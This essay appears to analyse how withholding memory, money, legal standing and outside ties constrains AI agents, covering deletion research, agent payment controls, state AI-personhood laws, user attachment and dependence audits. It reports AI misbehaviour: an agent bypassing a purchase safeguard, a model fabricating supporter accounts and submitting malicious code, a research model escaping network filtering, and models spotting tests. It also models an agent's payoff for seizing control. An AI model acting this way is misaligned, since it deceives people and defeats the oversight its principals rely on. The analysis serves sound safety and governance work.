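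In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the default. The software would label each memory with its source and scope, give it an expiry date, and keep doubtful or outdated memories from influencing important actions unless someone had verified them. They worry that a passing remark, once stored, will later be treated as established knowledge. They base the proposal on existing research and do not test it, but Chen and colleagues' result for short memories suggests that at least the "minimal" part is practical.

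### What survives a wiped session

Erasing an agent's memory leaves its trained weights unchanged. Developers have tried to remove particular knowledge from finished models, but DeChant notes that the methods are unreliable and that others have sometimes recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone. Because the weights remain, erasing memory is also a limited defence against a disloyal agent. Unlike a Mamluk who forgot a plot and might never think of it again, a model that found a way round the expense rules on Monday may well find it again on Tuesday if given the same files and task.

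Past sessions can also affect the weights of later models through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Agents now also help to train their successors. Deleting a conversation does not retrain a model that has already learned from it.

Files and code also persist after a conversation is deleted. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, saves notes and programs on a remote computer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deleting chat activity does not affect these files, and the user has to clear them separately in Spark's settings. The same problem occurs with ordinary business software. If an expense agent writes a script that automatically approves one vendor's invoices, the script keeps approving them even after the operator has deleted all records of the conversation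 in which the agent wrote it.

The web also holds records, since users post transcripts, developers publish test results, and agents leave public code and comments. DeChant expected that an agent's own history would be easy to keep from it. That is still reasonable for an agent that works inside one company, but less reasonable for a famous model that can search for its own name.

Summaries can outlive the data they came from. Chen and colleagues tested deletion on 50 sets of conversations, each containing a secret code. When they deleted the original message but kept the summaries, they could still recover the code in about 20 percent of cases, the same rate as when they deleted nothing. Deleting the message therefore had no effect on codes that had already passed into a summary. When they also rewrote, removed or blacked out the affected summary, recovery fell to zero. Real facts may well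 persist more often than these codes did, because a summary is much more likely to include a user's illness than a random string. The researchers checked only for exact matches, so they could not have detected a paraphrase.

Consumer products have this weakness by design. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned from the start, in February 2024, that deleting a chat did not erase the memories made from it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the older version of Claude's memory dropped a deleted conversation from its summary, whereas the current version keeps the memories until the user deletes them one by one. To make Gemini forget something it found in a connected app, a user has to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. Google adds that if a user deletes an email from Gmail, Gemini may take days to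 reflect the change.

*Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed that even without a memory store, models can carry information from one session to another through their own outputs.

### How assistants came to remember by default

OpenAI announced a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. It kept notes, mostly when a user said something like "remember this". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it made a more capable version the basis of the whole system. OpenAI says cutting the computing needed by a factor of about five made it practical to offer this to free users.

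Google followed in August 2025 with a setting, on by default, that let Gemini learn from past conversations (*Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). It was first available in selected countries and on one model. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users everywhere except Europe were getting it. Google later brought it to Britain, again on by default (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

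Claude went the longest without automatic memory. Willison recorded in September 2025 that it still began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones and searched old chats only when the user asked. That same week, Anthropic released automatic memory, at first for business customers. By August 2026 it was on by default for individual users, and Claude was saving memories during conversations. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, shares these memories when it runs in the cloud.

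| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Varies by plan and region; newest version off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for individuals, off for Team and Enterprise customers | On where Google has announced it |
| Effect of deleting a chat | May leave memories made from it | Leaves memories made from it | Stops Gemini from using that chat, but copies that human reviewers saw remain for up to three years |
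| Chat that adds no memories | Temporary chat, which can still use old memories unless the user opts out | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

All three companies give similar reasons for offering memory: people dislike repeating themselves, and an assistant that has information about their projects gives better answers. Competition probably also played a part, since Google and Anthropic both now help customers transfer their memories from rival assistants. Such transfers provide another way around any restriction on memory, because a user can paste into one system what another has stored.

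Memory has spread among AI agents because it is useful, much as the Ming court let its eunuchs learn to read because it needed clerks. *DriftGuard* calls memory a standard component of commercial agents, including coding assistants that reuse what they know of a codebase. Restrictions have lasted best where somebody has a legal duty or a compliance department. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with public-sector agreements or agreements under the American health-privacy law. It has also tightened a default for Enterprise customers, whose older memory feature was on unless an owner switched it off. A designer who wants an agent to stay stateless for years should expect steady pressure from users to add memory, and should give someone the authority to refuse.

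### What forgetting costs the principal

People cannot watch everything an agent does, so DeChant expects them to rely on the agent's own record of its actions. A stateless agent has no such record. If a company asks it why it paid a forged hotel bill last month, it can only guess, and the guess may sound convincing. A reliable explanation would have to start from an accurate record of what the agent did, kept by someone else.

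The obvious remedy is to keep a log that the agent cannot read. This gives the principal most of the benefit of monitoring without letting the agent remember its past activity. I see no good safety argument for wiping an agent's memory without keeping such a log.

 

Existing products fall short of this. Anthropic logs when an organisation's owner turns memory on or off, but not when individual members edit what Claude remembers. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. An employer who discovers two months later that an agent approved a fraudulent payment may therefore be unable to establish what was in the agent's memory at the time.

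A principal who withholds memory also loses a way to correct the agent. DeChant suggests adding records of bad episodes to an agent's memory as warnings. If an agent has no memory, someone has to put those warnings in the instructions for every session.

Withholding memory also weakens reputation as a reason for an agent to stay honest. Suppose that cheating would gain an agent 5 today, while honesty would keep the principal's trust, which is worth 1 to the agent in each of the next 20 sessions. An agent that gives those later sessions full weight does better by staying honest, because 20 is more than 5. One that cares only about the present session does better by cheating. Training might make an agent without memory care about later sessions, but the agent still could not tell whether an earlier session had already destroyed the trust it was trying to protect.

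If the agent promises on Monday to report every duplicate receipt, it will not remember the promise on Tuesday either. The company can write the promise into Tuesday's instructions, but then it is just another instruction, and an attacker who can write to the context window could invent a different one. The agent also cannot check whether people have kept their promises to it, which matters to anyone who hopes to gain its cooperation by offering something in return.

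### Signs that a restriction is failing

An operator can look for most of these signs without knowing what the agent is pursuing:

- A planted code comes back. The operator mentions a random code in one session, deletes it by the normal procedure and asks for it in the next, much as Chen and colleagues did. The operator should repeat the test with an ordinary fact, which a summary is more likely to preserve.
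- Planted instructions spread between sessions. Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring how often this happens, and how often a controlled attack extracts sensitive memories. In an agent that is supposed to be stateless, any spread at all means that the operator has missed a channel.
- The agent behaves better on old safety tests than on new ones of the same kind. It may have met the old ones before, either in a stored record or in training.
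- Files appear that nobody asked for, especially notes that would make sense only to a later session.
- Answers draw on facts that are missing from both the visible memory and the current conversation.
- Exceptions accumulate. Staff switch memory on for one urgent project and leave it on, or expiry dates pass and the memories remain.
- Reviewers approve every memory they see. The operator can slip in a few false entries and count how many the reviewers catch.

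## Withholding money, legal standing and outside ties

An agent that starts every session without memories can still spend a great deal if it has access to a company account, even if it owns no money itself. An owner can save what is left over, move it to another bank or spend it on anything, while an agent spending someone else's money can do only what its permission and the payment software allow, and the owner can withdraw that permission. Denying an agent money in the strict sense means barring it from owning any. Barring it from spending as well is a harder choice, because the agent then can't do tasks that require payment, such as booking a flight.

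### How an agent spends money it does not own

Suppose a company wants an agent to book its business trips. With invented amounts, the arrangement might work like this:

1. The company puts an allowance of $5,000 a month on a card or in a wallet, an account that software can pay from. The money still belongs to the company.
2. It lists the approved payees, such as two airlines and a hotel chain.
3. It sets limits. The agent may pay up to $400 by itself, and a manager must approve anything larger.
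4. The agent asks to pay $310 for a room. The payment software compares the request with the rules, then pays or refuses.
5. The software records the payment and the instruction behind it.
6. If something goes wrong, the company revokes the agent's credential. Later payments fail, but the company may not recover money that has already gone.

The fourth step protects the company only if a system outside the agent enforces the check. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton) describes a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent bypassed its own safeguard and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. If the card issuer had enforced a $20 limit, the payment would have failed whatever the agent did.

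Payment companies are now building such checks. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched wallets for AI agents that let owners cap spending per session and per transaction. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues describe several competing standards in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, including one led by Google, one from Coinbase, and one written by the payments company Stripe and its partner Tempo. In Google's version, the user signs a "mandate" with a cryptographic key. The mandate records what the user told the agent to look for and the user's final approval of the purchase, so the parties can later check whether the agent had permission. No court or regulator has yet tested such a record.

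American law also gives companies a reason to avoid controls that a cautious designer would want. A business that handles other people's money generally needs a licence in each state where it operates. According to Klungness and colleagues, software that only carries out payments a user has already authorised probably doesn't need one. A platform that can pause or redirect a payment, or that holds a key to the wallet, may need one, even if it keeps that power only to prevent fraud. A company that keeps the power to stop a misbehaving agent could therefore face much more regulation.

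It is also unclear who pays for an agent's mistakes. Federal rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against payments they did not authorise, but do not settle whether giving an agent access to a bank account authorises everything it buys. A customer whose agent ignored instructions might have no standard way to dispute the resulting charge.

### Using the payment system to control agents

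Denton works in the payments division of the Bank of England and wrote the proposal for its staff blog, whose posts are not official Bank positions. The proposal's premise is that a finished AI model becomes much more capable when it gains access to tools, and that money is one of the most useful tools. An agent with money could hire people, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising. In 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA.

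Most payments also pass through a small number of banks, card networks and clearing systems, which can see them and block them. Governments already use these institutions against money laundering and to enforce sanctions. Denton suggests using them in the same way for AI agents, while leaving people's own accounts alone. Regulators could:

- require owners to register any wallet that an agent controls
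- manage more closely the software connections through which agents reach payment services
- cap the number or value of payments, or restrict what they are for
- flag unusual activity and pass it to a person
- prepare in advance to cut agents off in an emergency

These measures are attractive because officials could reverse them. If fears about agents proved exaggerated, officials could raise the caps or drop the registration rule, whereas nobody can easily recall a model once its weights have spread. Denton leaves open who would be in charge, but suggests that central banks might handle threats to financial stability while consumer regulators kept the register.

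An agent could get round such a system by holding cryptocurrency in a wallet under a false name. Denton replies that most workers and suppliers still want ordinary money, so regulators could watch the exchanges where people convert between the two. That is a good answer for an agent that has to pay wages, but a weaker one for an agent that buys only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency. As more sellers accept it, the exchanges will matter less.

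Denton also writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", which goes too far. Lack of financial access would certainly hamper an agent that had escaped its owner. But an agent working normally for a principal can affect very large sums without making any payments itself, because the principal makes them on its advice.

### An agent that owns nothing and directs a budget

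*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides on the shop's stock and prices and hires its employees. Luna can do this without owning property.

An agent in such a position can have considerable power. Suppose a larger business, a retail chain, spends $20 million a year on goods and lets an agent choose the suppliers. The agent has no account, the finance department pays every invoice, and a manager must approve any order above $5,000.

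Suppose the agent comes to favour one supplier, perhaps because the supplier's product descriptions resemble text the agent was trained to prefer. It moves 5 percent of the budget, or $1 million, to this supplier in 250 orders of $4,000 each. Every order is below the limit, so no manager sees any of them. If the supplier makes a 10 percent profit on its sales, it gains $100,000 a year from the agent's preference.

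The supplier then has reason to learn what the agent likes and write its offers accordingly. It also has reason to complain if the chain plans to replace the agent. Both can happen even if the agent doesn't want an ally. If the agent does pursue an aim of its own, it has something valuable to offer in return for help. The chamberlains who controlled access to Roman emperors were in a similar position, although they also kept the gold they were given.

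The chain could catch the shift by reviewing each supplier's share of the total every month and comparing prices, but not by checking that the agent owned nothing. The agent's chance of getting its way against the principal depends on its control of the budget and hardly at all on what it owns.

### What the laws on AI personhood change

American law treats an AI agent as a tool, so an agent could not own property or serve as a company officer even before any legislature addressed the question. Four states have nevertheless passed laws on it, and others have considered longer bills.

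| State | What the measure does | Ownership, company office, marriage | Who is liable for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Bars granting AI personhood | No specific rule | No rule | In force |
| North Dakota (2023) | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | No specific rule | No rule | In force |
| Utah (2024) | Bars public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | No specific rule | No rule | In force, with a court challenge |
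| Tennessee (2026) | Leaves AI, software and machines out of the definition of "person" | No specific rule | No rule | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bars AI personhood and declares AI nonsentient | Bars ownership, voids the other two | Owner or user, and developer for defects | No vote as of July 2026 |
| Missouri HB 1746 | Bars AI personhood and declares AI nonsentient | Bars ownership, voids the other two | Owner or user, and developer for defects | Died in 2026 |
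| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Bars AI personhood | Aims to deny AI the rights of employees and spouses | Sponsor wants it to stay with companies | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |

Idaho's *House Bill 720* (Idaho Legislature, 2022) denied personhood to AI in the same sentence as animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". AI was not the main worry. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reviews the hearings, in which the sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

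As introduced, North Dakota's bill would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI, which would have disrupted most of the state's commercial law. Legislators replaced the ban with a definition, and the version they passed, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, counts organisations as persons but excludes AI. Liebman points out that a definition only tells courts how to read the word "person" in the state's code and does not forbid anyone from granting personhood.

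Utah's ban is the broadest of the four. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) covers AI, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, and it binds courts as well as the legislature. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, objects mainly to the restriction on courts. Its lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), calls the law vague and unconstitutional and argues that legislators have taken over a question that belongs to judges.

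Tennessee followed North Dakota and passed a definition. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, and dates the new chapter of law to 28 April 2026. The law firm Orrick's tracker gives 23 April for the Senate version.

The bills in Ohio and Missouri are much more detailed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company's director, officer or manager. An AI system could not own land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets. Whatever it earned or managed would belong to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill does not specify what happens when three different companies fill those roles. The Missouri House's *HB 1746* is nearly identical.

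Neither bill has become law. In July 2026, the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page listed three hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. The bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this month unless both chambers pass it. In Missouri, a committee approved the bill 9 to 0 on 30 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *MO HB1746* (2026). Ungovr, a site that tracks AI law, reports that it died when the legislature adjourned, partly because President Trump had told states to leave AI to the federal government and legislators feared losing nearly $900 million in broadband money.

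Oklahoma's bill came closer, passing the House 94 to 2 in March, but the Senate did not take it up. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, believes the president's order would have allowed it and told reporters he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed a similar law in September. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that it would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

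### Human accountability and the charge of haste

The sponsors' best argument is that legal personhood for AI could leave accident victims uncompensated. If an AI system were a legal person with no assets, a company could let it take the blame for an accident, and the victim would win a judgment the system could not pay. Maynard said he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI". *Machines are tools people are persons*, on the Tennessee sponsor's campaign site, Elect Michele, makes the same case and adds that the law does not restrict business or change corporate law.

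Ohio's bill does the most for this aim. It makes the owner or user who directed the system responsible for harm, and holds developers liable if a defect caused the harm. That is narrower than Signal Ohio's report that developers would bear responsibility for any harm, although the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, so a developer might count as one. A company could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had bought a system labelled "aligned". Victims could also seek damages from a parent company that had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay them. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill.

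By contrast, the four laws in force do little directly about accountability. They assign no liability, so victims must still rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Instead, they make it harder for a court to recognise an AI system as a person later.

Tony Rost, who runs a nonprofit called The Harder Problem, thinks legislators have acted too soon. Rost's article in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, objects that none of these measures expires or provides for a review, and that some declare as fact that AI has no inner experience. The median estimate in a survey of 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 percent chance that some AI system would have inner experience within a decade. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness and that companies should not be able to blame their software. Rost proposes letting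 the laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or requiring a review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. The sponsor of Ohio's measure justified being certain on the religious ground that humans bear the image of God, a belief that scientific findings would be unlikely to change.

Liebman objects that the laws express political and religious views about who matters and have no consistent theory behind them. In the dominant legal theory, a person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which already includes corporations, ships and towns. The sponsor of Utah's law described a person as "a human being, and that's it", yet the state treats companies as persons.

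Any legislature can repeal its own statutes, so Rost overstates the case in saying that the laws close the question permanently. But the criticism of the sentience clauses is sound, because making the owner pay for harm requires no view about consciousness, and Tennessee did so without one. The liability rules are the useful part of these bills for a designer because they give the principal a reason to supervise the agent. They do not make the agent more dependent, because it could not own anything before these bills.

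### Why a bar on title does not bar influence

If Ohio's bill applied to a shop like Andon Market, the agent could not be its manager. The owner would have to appoint a person to sign the orders and employment contracts, but the agent could still recommend what to stock and whom to hire. If the manager approved 98 of every 100 recommendations without looking closely, the shop would run much as before. The manager would resemble the Ming emperors who issued commands their eunuchs had written out. The bill also requires owners to keep "proper oversight and control" of systems that could affect people's welfare or property. This clause addresses the problem more directly than the ban on AI managers, but someone would still have to decide how many recommendations a manager could approve without close review.

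Barring AI agents from owning property leaves a similar gap. Someone who admires an agent can open an account in their own name and spend the money as the agent advises, much as Mamluk commanders kept land for their families by placing it in endowments. The account would really belong to that person, so a ban on AI agents owning property would not apply to it.

Delaware is considering a more formal arrangement, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose daily business an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state. An AIC could hold property, take on debts and sue in its own name, all at the agent's direction. A single person or firm would back the company and keep it supplied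 with capital, and the agent itself would own nothing.

As safeguards, the plan would have a committee decide which companies to admit, and would require each company to keep a log and tell its customers it was part of a test. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents anyway, and that a ban would push them offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

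In Ohio the owner or user would be responsible for the harm, whereas in Delaware's test the person behind the company would normally lose only the capital they had put in, unless they had underfunded it, committed fraud or wilfully broken the law. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such limits have a weakness, because AI companies cost almost nothing to create and an owner can divide one business among many of them (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If an owner splits $1 million of capital equally among 100 companies and one of them causes $100,000 of damage, the victim can recover only that company's $10,000.

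The Delaware proposal was still a draft in November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Quinn notes that it would keep many of the companies' filings out of reach of public-records requests, which seems at odds with the promise of a test in the open. The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose the idea outright. They believe it would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation, and that almost any such grant leads towards people losing control. They would require a human to control every AI system, and would have owners register their systems and keep decision records that a court could read.

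Tennessee's law probably wouldn't block a company run by an AI agent, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Ohio's bill might, since it would void the appointment of an AI as manager of any legal entity. Anyone relying on a state's ban on AI personhood should therefore check whether it covers such companies.

### Users who defend a model

Besides money and legal standing, AI systems can gain influence from the ties people form to them. A design can try to withhold these ties too, but a company cannot cancel them as it can cancel a credential.

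On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

GPT-4o had no property or rights, and there is no evidence that it organised the campaign against its removal. Its users did that themselves, because they liked it. In that limited sense they acted as a political constituency, a group that will make trouble for anyone who removes the person or thing it supports. They had some leverage because they paid for subscriptions and could embarrass the company in public. They delayed the removal by about six months, which suggests that such support can postpone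 a decision more easily than prevent it. It is impossible to tell how many users were defending a companion and how many just wanted a familiar tool.

The same thing could happen repeatedly without any model intending it. Companies train assistants partly on what users approve of, which makes them pleasant to deal with. A company may have to bring back a well-loved model after withdrawing it, but will hear few complaints about an unpopular one, so over time the models people are fond of will tend to stay in service longer. If one of these models had a fault and needed to be shut down quickly, its users might resist and might not believe the explanation.

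Many people could form such ties. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey cannot show whether the loneliness came first. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of them used AI in addition to human company. The figures count anyone who had ever tried it. The share who would campaign for a particular model is surely much smaller, and nobody seems to have measured it.

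The sponsors of the bills against AI personhood have noticed these attachments. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Maynard mentions people who try to marry their AI companions, and insists that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer. But a law that voids such a marriage does not end the attachment, and the person can still act on it by voting, writing to legislators or cancelling a subscription.

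A company can reduce this problem before it needs to withdraw a model by announcing an end date at launch and by not designing a work assistant to act like a friend. People are unlikely to grow attached to an agent that only processes invoices in the background.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

An agent can also invent people who appear to support it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute reports that no harm resulted. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

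The model had no legal standing under any of the American laws above. That made no difference to the maintainer, who saw only accounts and messages. Much of what people treat as standing online comes from having a name, a profile and others who appear to agree, and software can produce all of these. Denton's register of wallets would not have stopped the model either, since many online accounts are free.

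The testers had given the model a cybersecurity task, and it seems to have used the fake supporters to get it done. The incident doesn't show that the model wanted independence or was trying to leave its principal's service. This makes the case more worrying for anyone relying on an agent's dependence, because an agent with no outside option that is pursuing exactly what its principal assigned may still invent allies if they are useful.

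When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. A principal therefore can't reliably predict whether an agent will take an action from the agent's stated opinion of it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved partly because they were better at recognizing tests.

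The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it does not show how often the released product would act this way. It does support withholding outside connections, since without one the model could not have reached the maintainer or opened an account. Withholding them removes the means to do these things, so it would work equally well on an agent that did not depend on anyone.

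### Copies of one model

Suppose a company cuts off every outside channel, so its agents can't reach the internet or talk to customers. If the company runs 50 copies of one model, those copies still share the same weights and training, which no network rule can remove.

Copies of a model tend to reach the same conclusion when given the same files and the same request. Unlike Mamluks, who were bound by loyalty to their corps, the copies can behave alike without caring about one another or even knowing that the others exist. Instructions can make them differ, as when one copy bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, but both will probably have any weakness that comes from training.

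This matters most when one copy checks another. Suppose an agent that reviews receipts misses 10 forgeries in every 100. If a second reviewer also misses 10 in 100, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, only about 1 forgery in 100 will get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that makes the same mistakes, all 10 will get past, and the second review adds nothing. Stopping the two agents from communicating would not help, because they make the same mistakes without communicating.

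Different companies can share the problem without knowing it, because most widely used agents run on a few families of models. Zucca argues that this undermines insurance. Suppose 1,000 small AI-run companies each put $10,000 into a common fund, for a total of $10 million, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs $100,000. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year and the fund pays out $1 million. If all the companies run on one model and the danger is a single hidden defect, the average yearly cost is the same. But nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 companies fail together and cause $100 million of damage, ten times what the fund holds.

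Zucca adds that the model's developer is then best placed to prevent the loss, but bears only a small part of the cost under current liability rules. Ohio's bill would let victims sue a developer over a defect, which might help if they could prove the defect caused the harm.

A company can measure how alike its agents are. It can mix 100 known forgeries into a batch of receipts, have both reviewers check the batch separately, and compare which forgeries each missed. If each misses 10 and nine of those are the same, the second reviewer has caught only one forgery that the first missed.

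## Measuring how far people depend on their AI agents

A company can test how often its agents make the same mistakes, but it also needs to know whether it could manage without them. If it couldn't, it may have to keep using agents it no longer trusts, even if those agents own very little.

### Why denial leaves the agent's power in place

Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence, and measured power by how much resistance it can overcome. An agent's power over a company is therefore how much the company would put up with to avoid losing the agent. This power exists even if nobody uses it. The company may notice it only when it wants to refuse a price rise or withdraw a faulty model and finds that it depends on the agent too much to do so.

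Suppose we score each side's dependence on the other from 0 to 10. The agent starts at 4 and the company at 8, so the agent has the advantage. Denying the agent resources, memory and independent standing raises its score to 9, which gives the company a slight advantage. But the company's score is still 8, so it would put up with just as much from the agent as before. Emerson argued that, among people, two parties who need each other badly can each have a strong hold on the other, even when their power is equal.

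His four ways of restoring balance are also open to a principal that finds itself the weaker party:

1. It can want less, for instance by no longer promising customers an answer at night.
2. It can find other sources, such as trained staff or a second supplier.
3. It can make the relation more valuable to the other side through pay or prestige. This may work on the company that supplies the agent, but it works on the agent only if the agent values what it receives.
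4. It can join with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. Several customers might negotiate together with one supplier.

Emerson also thought that scarcity largely decides how much a group values a role. He suspected that a baseball team values its pitcher more than its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, rather than because pitching matters more. Someone measuring dependence on AI agents should therefore ask how long it would take to replace the agents, as well as how important their work is.

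### A dependence audit

A company can measure its dependence on AI agents one function at a time. The table below uses invented figures for a wholesaler with 80 employees. The last column is the time needed to replace the agents multiplied by the loss per day without them.

| Function | Share done by agents | Time to replace them | Loss per day without them | Who can check their work | Total loss |
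|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | 90% | 5 days | $2,000 | Two bookkeepers who used to do it | $10,000 |
| Answering customers | 70% | 20 days | $3,000 | Anyone in sales | $60,000 |
| Ordering stock | 95% | 60 days | $15,000 | One buyer, who reads the agent's summaries | $900,000 |
| Maintaining software | 80% | 120 days | $1,000 | Nobody on the staff | $120,000 |

Emerson did not say how the two parts of dependence combine. Multiplying them is the simplest choice, but it assumes the daily loss stays the same until a replacement is ready. In practice, customers may wait a week and then leave for good.

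More than four-fifths of the wholesaler's total exposure comes from ordering stock. Agents handle nearly as large a share of the invoices as of the stock orders, but the bookkeepers could take the invoices back within a week. The agents' share of each task is still worth recording because people who stop doing a job gradually forget how to do it, so if the share rises, people will probably need longer to take the work back later.

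The column on checking shows that software is more than a minor problem. Nobody on the wholesaler's staff can judge the agents' code, so the company may already be losing money to faults it hasn't found. The wholesaler should also ask which underlying model a replacement would run on. A second supplier that uses the same model would help in a dispute over price, but not if the model had a fault.

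Managers are likely to underestimate how long it would take to replace their AI agents, and the best way to find out is to switch the agents off on purpose. If 200 invoices are normally paid in a day and the bookkeepers manage only 60 by themselves, the company learns how much it depends on the agents from a planned test rather than an unexpected outage.

### The same agents in two companies

Two hypothetical insurers use identical agents to process claims. The agents keep no memories, own nothing, have no legal standing and can't reach anyone outside the company. Each insurer would lose $20,000 a day without the agents.

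The first insurer's clerks still handle some claims every week, and it has a contract with another supplier. It could replace the agents in one day, at a cost of $20,000. The second has dismissed its clerks, and its rules for unusual claims now exist only in scripts the agents wrote. Replacing the agents would take it about 180 days and cost $3.6 million.

Now suppose the agents develop a fault that costs each company $5,000 a day. The first insurer gains by replacing them if the fault would otherwise last more than four days. The second gains only if it would last more than 720 days, or nearly two years, so it will probably keep the faulty agents, even though they have not asked for anything and may not be pursuing any goal. The agents' supplier could exploit the second insurer's dependence by raising its price, and a thief who took control of the agents could exploit it too.

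Reverse dependence also makes punishment less credible. In the earlier arithmetic, continued service was worth 10 to the agent, a successful seizure 100 and a failed one nothing, so attempting a seizure had the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeded 0.10. That assumed the principal would get rid of an agent it caught. If the second insurer has to keep the agent anyway, failure might leave the agent with 8 instead of nothing. The threshold then falls to (10 − 8) / (100 − 8), or about 0.02. The second insurer can therefore deter its agents much less, even though both insurers have denied their agents the same things.

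### How much AI companies need their own models

AI developers publish some of the figures such an audit needs. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Both can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing it. The figures suggest that DeepMind still has people who understand most of what it changes, which should make the agents easier to replace. But about 12 percent of changes needed no such help, and the figures don't measure how long the engineers would take to write the other 88 percent without AI.

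Anthropic's models also write most of its code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, based on the company's August risk report, that AI has made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Giving up AI would slow research by a third if AI makes it 1.5 times as fast, and by half if AI makes it twice as fast. By the company's own estimate, working without AI would therefore have slowed its research by at most about half. This assumes that its staff can still work as they did before AI, which becomes less certain the longer they rely on it.

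Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators placed inside a company may not be able to settle the question.

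### Stopping quickly and staying stopped

On 20 September 2026, while trying to answer a research question, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

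OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also trains these models without internet access.

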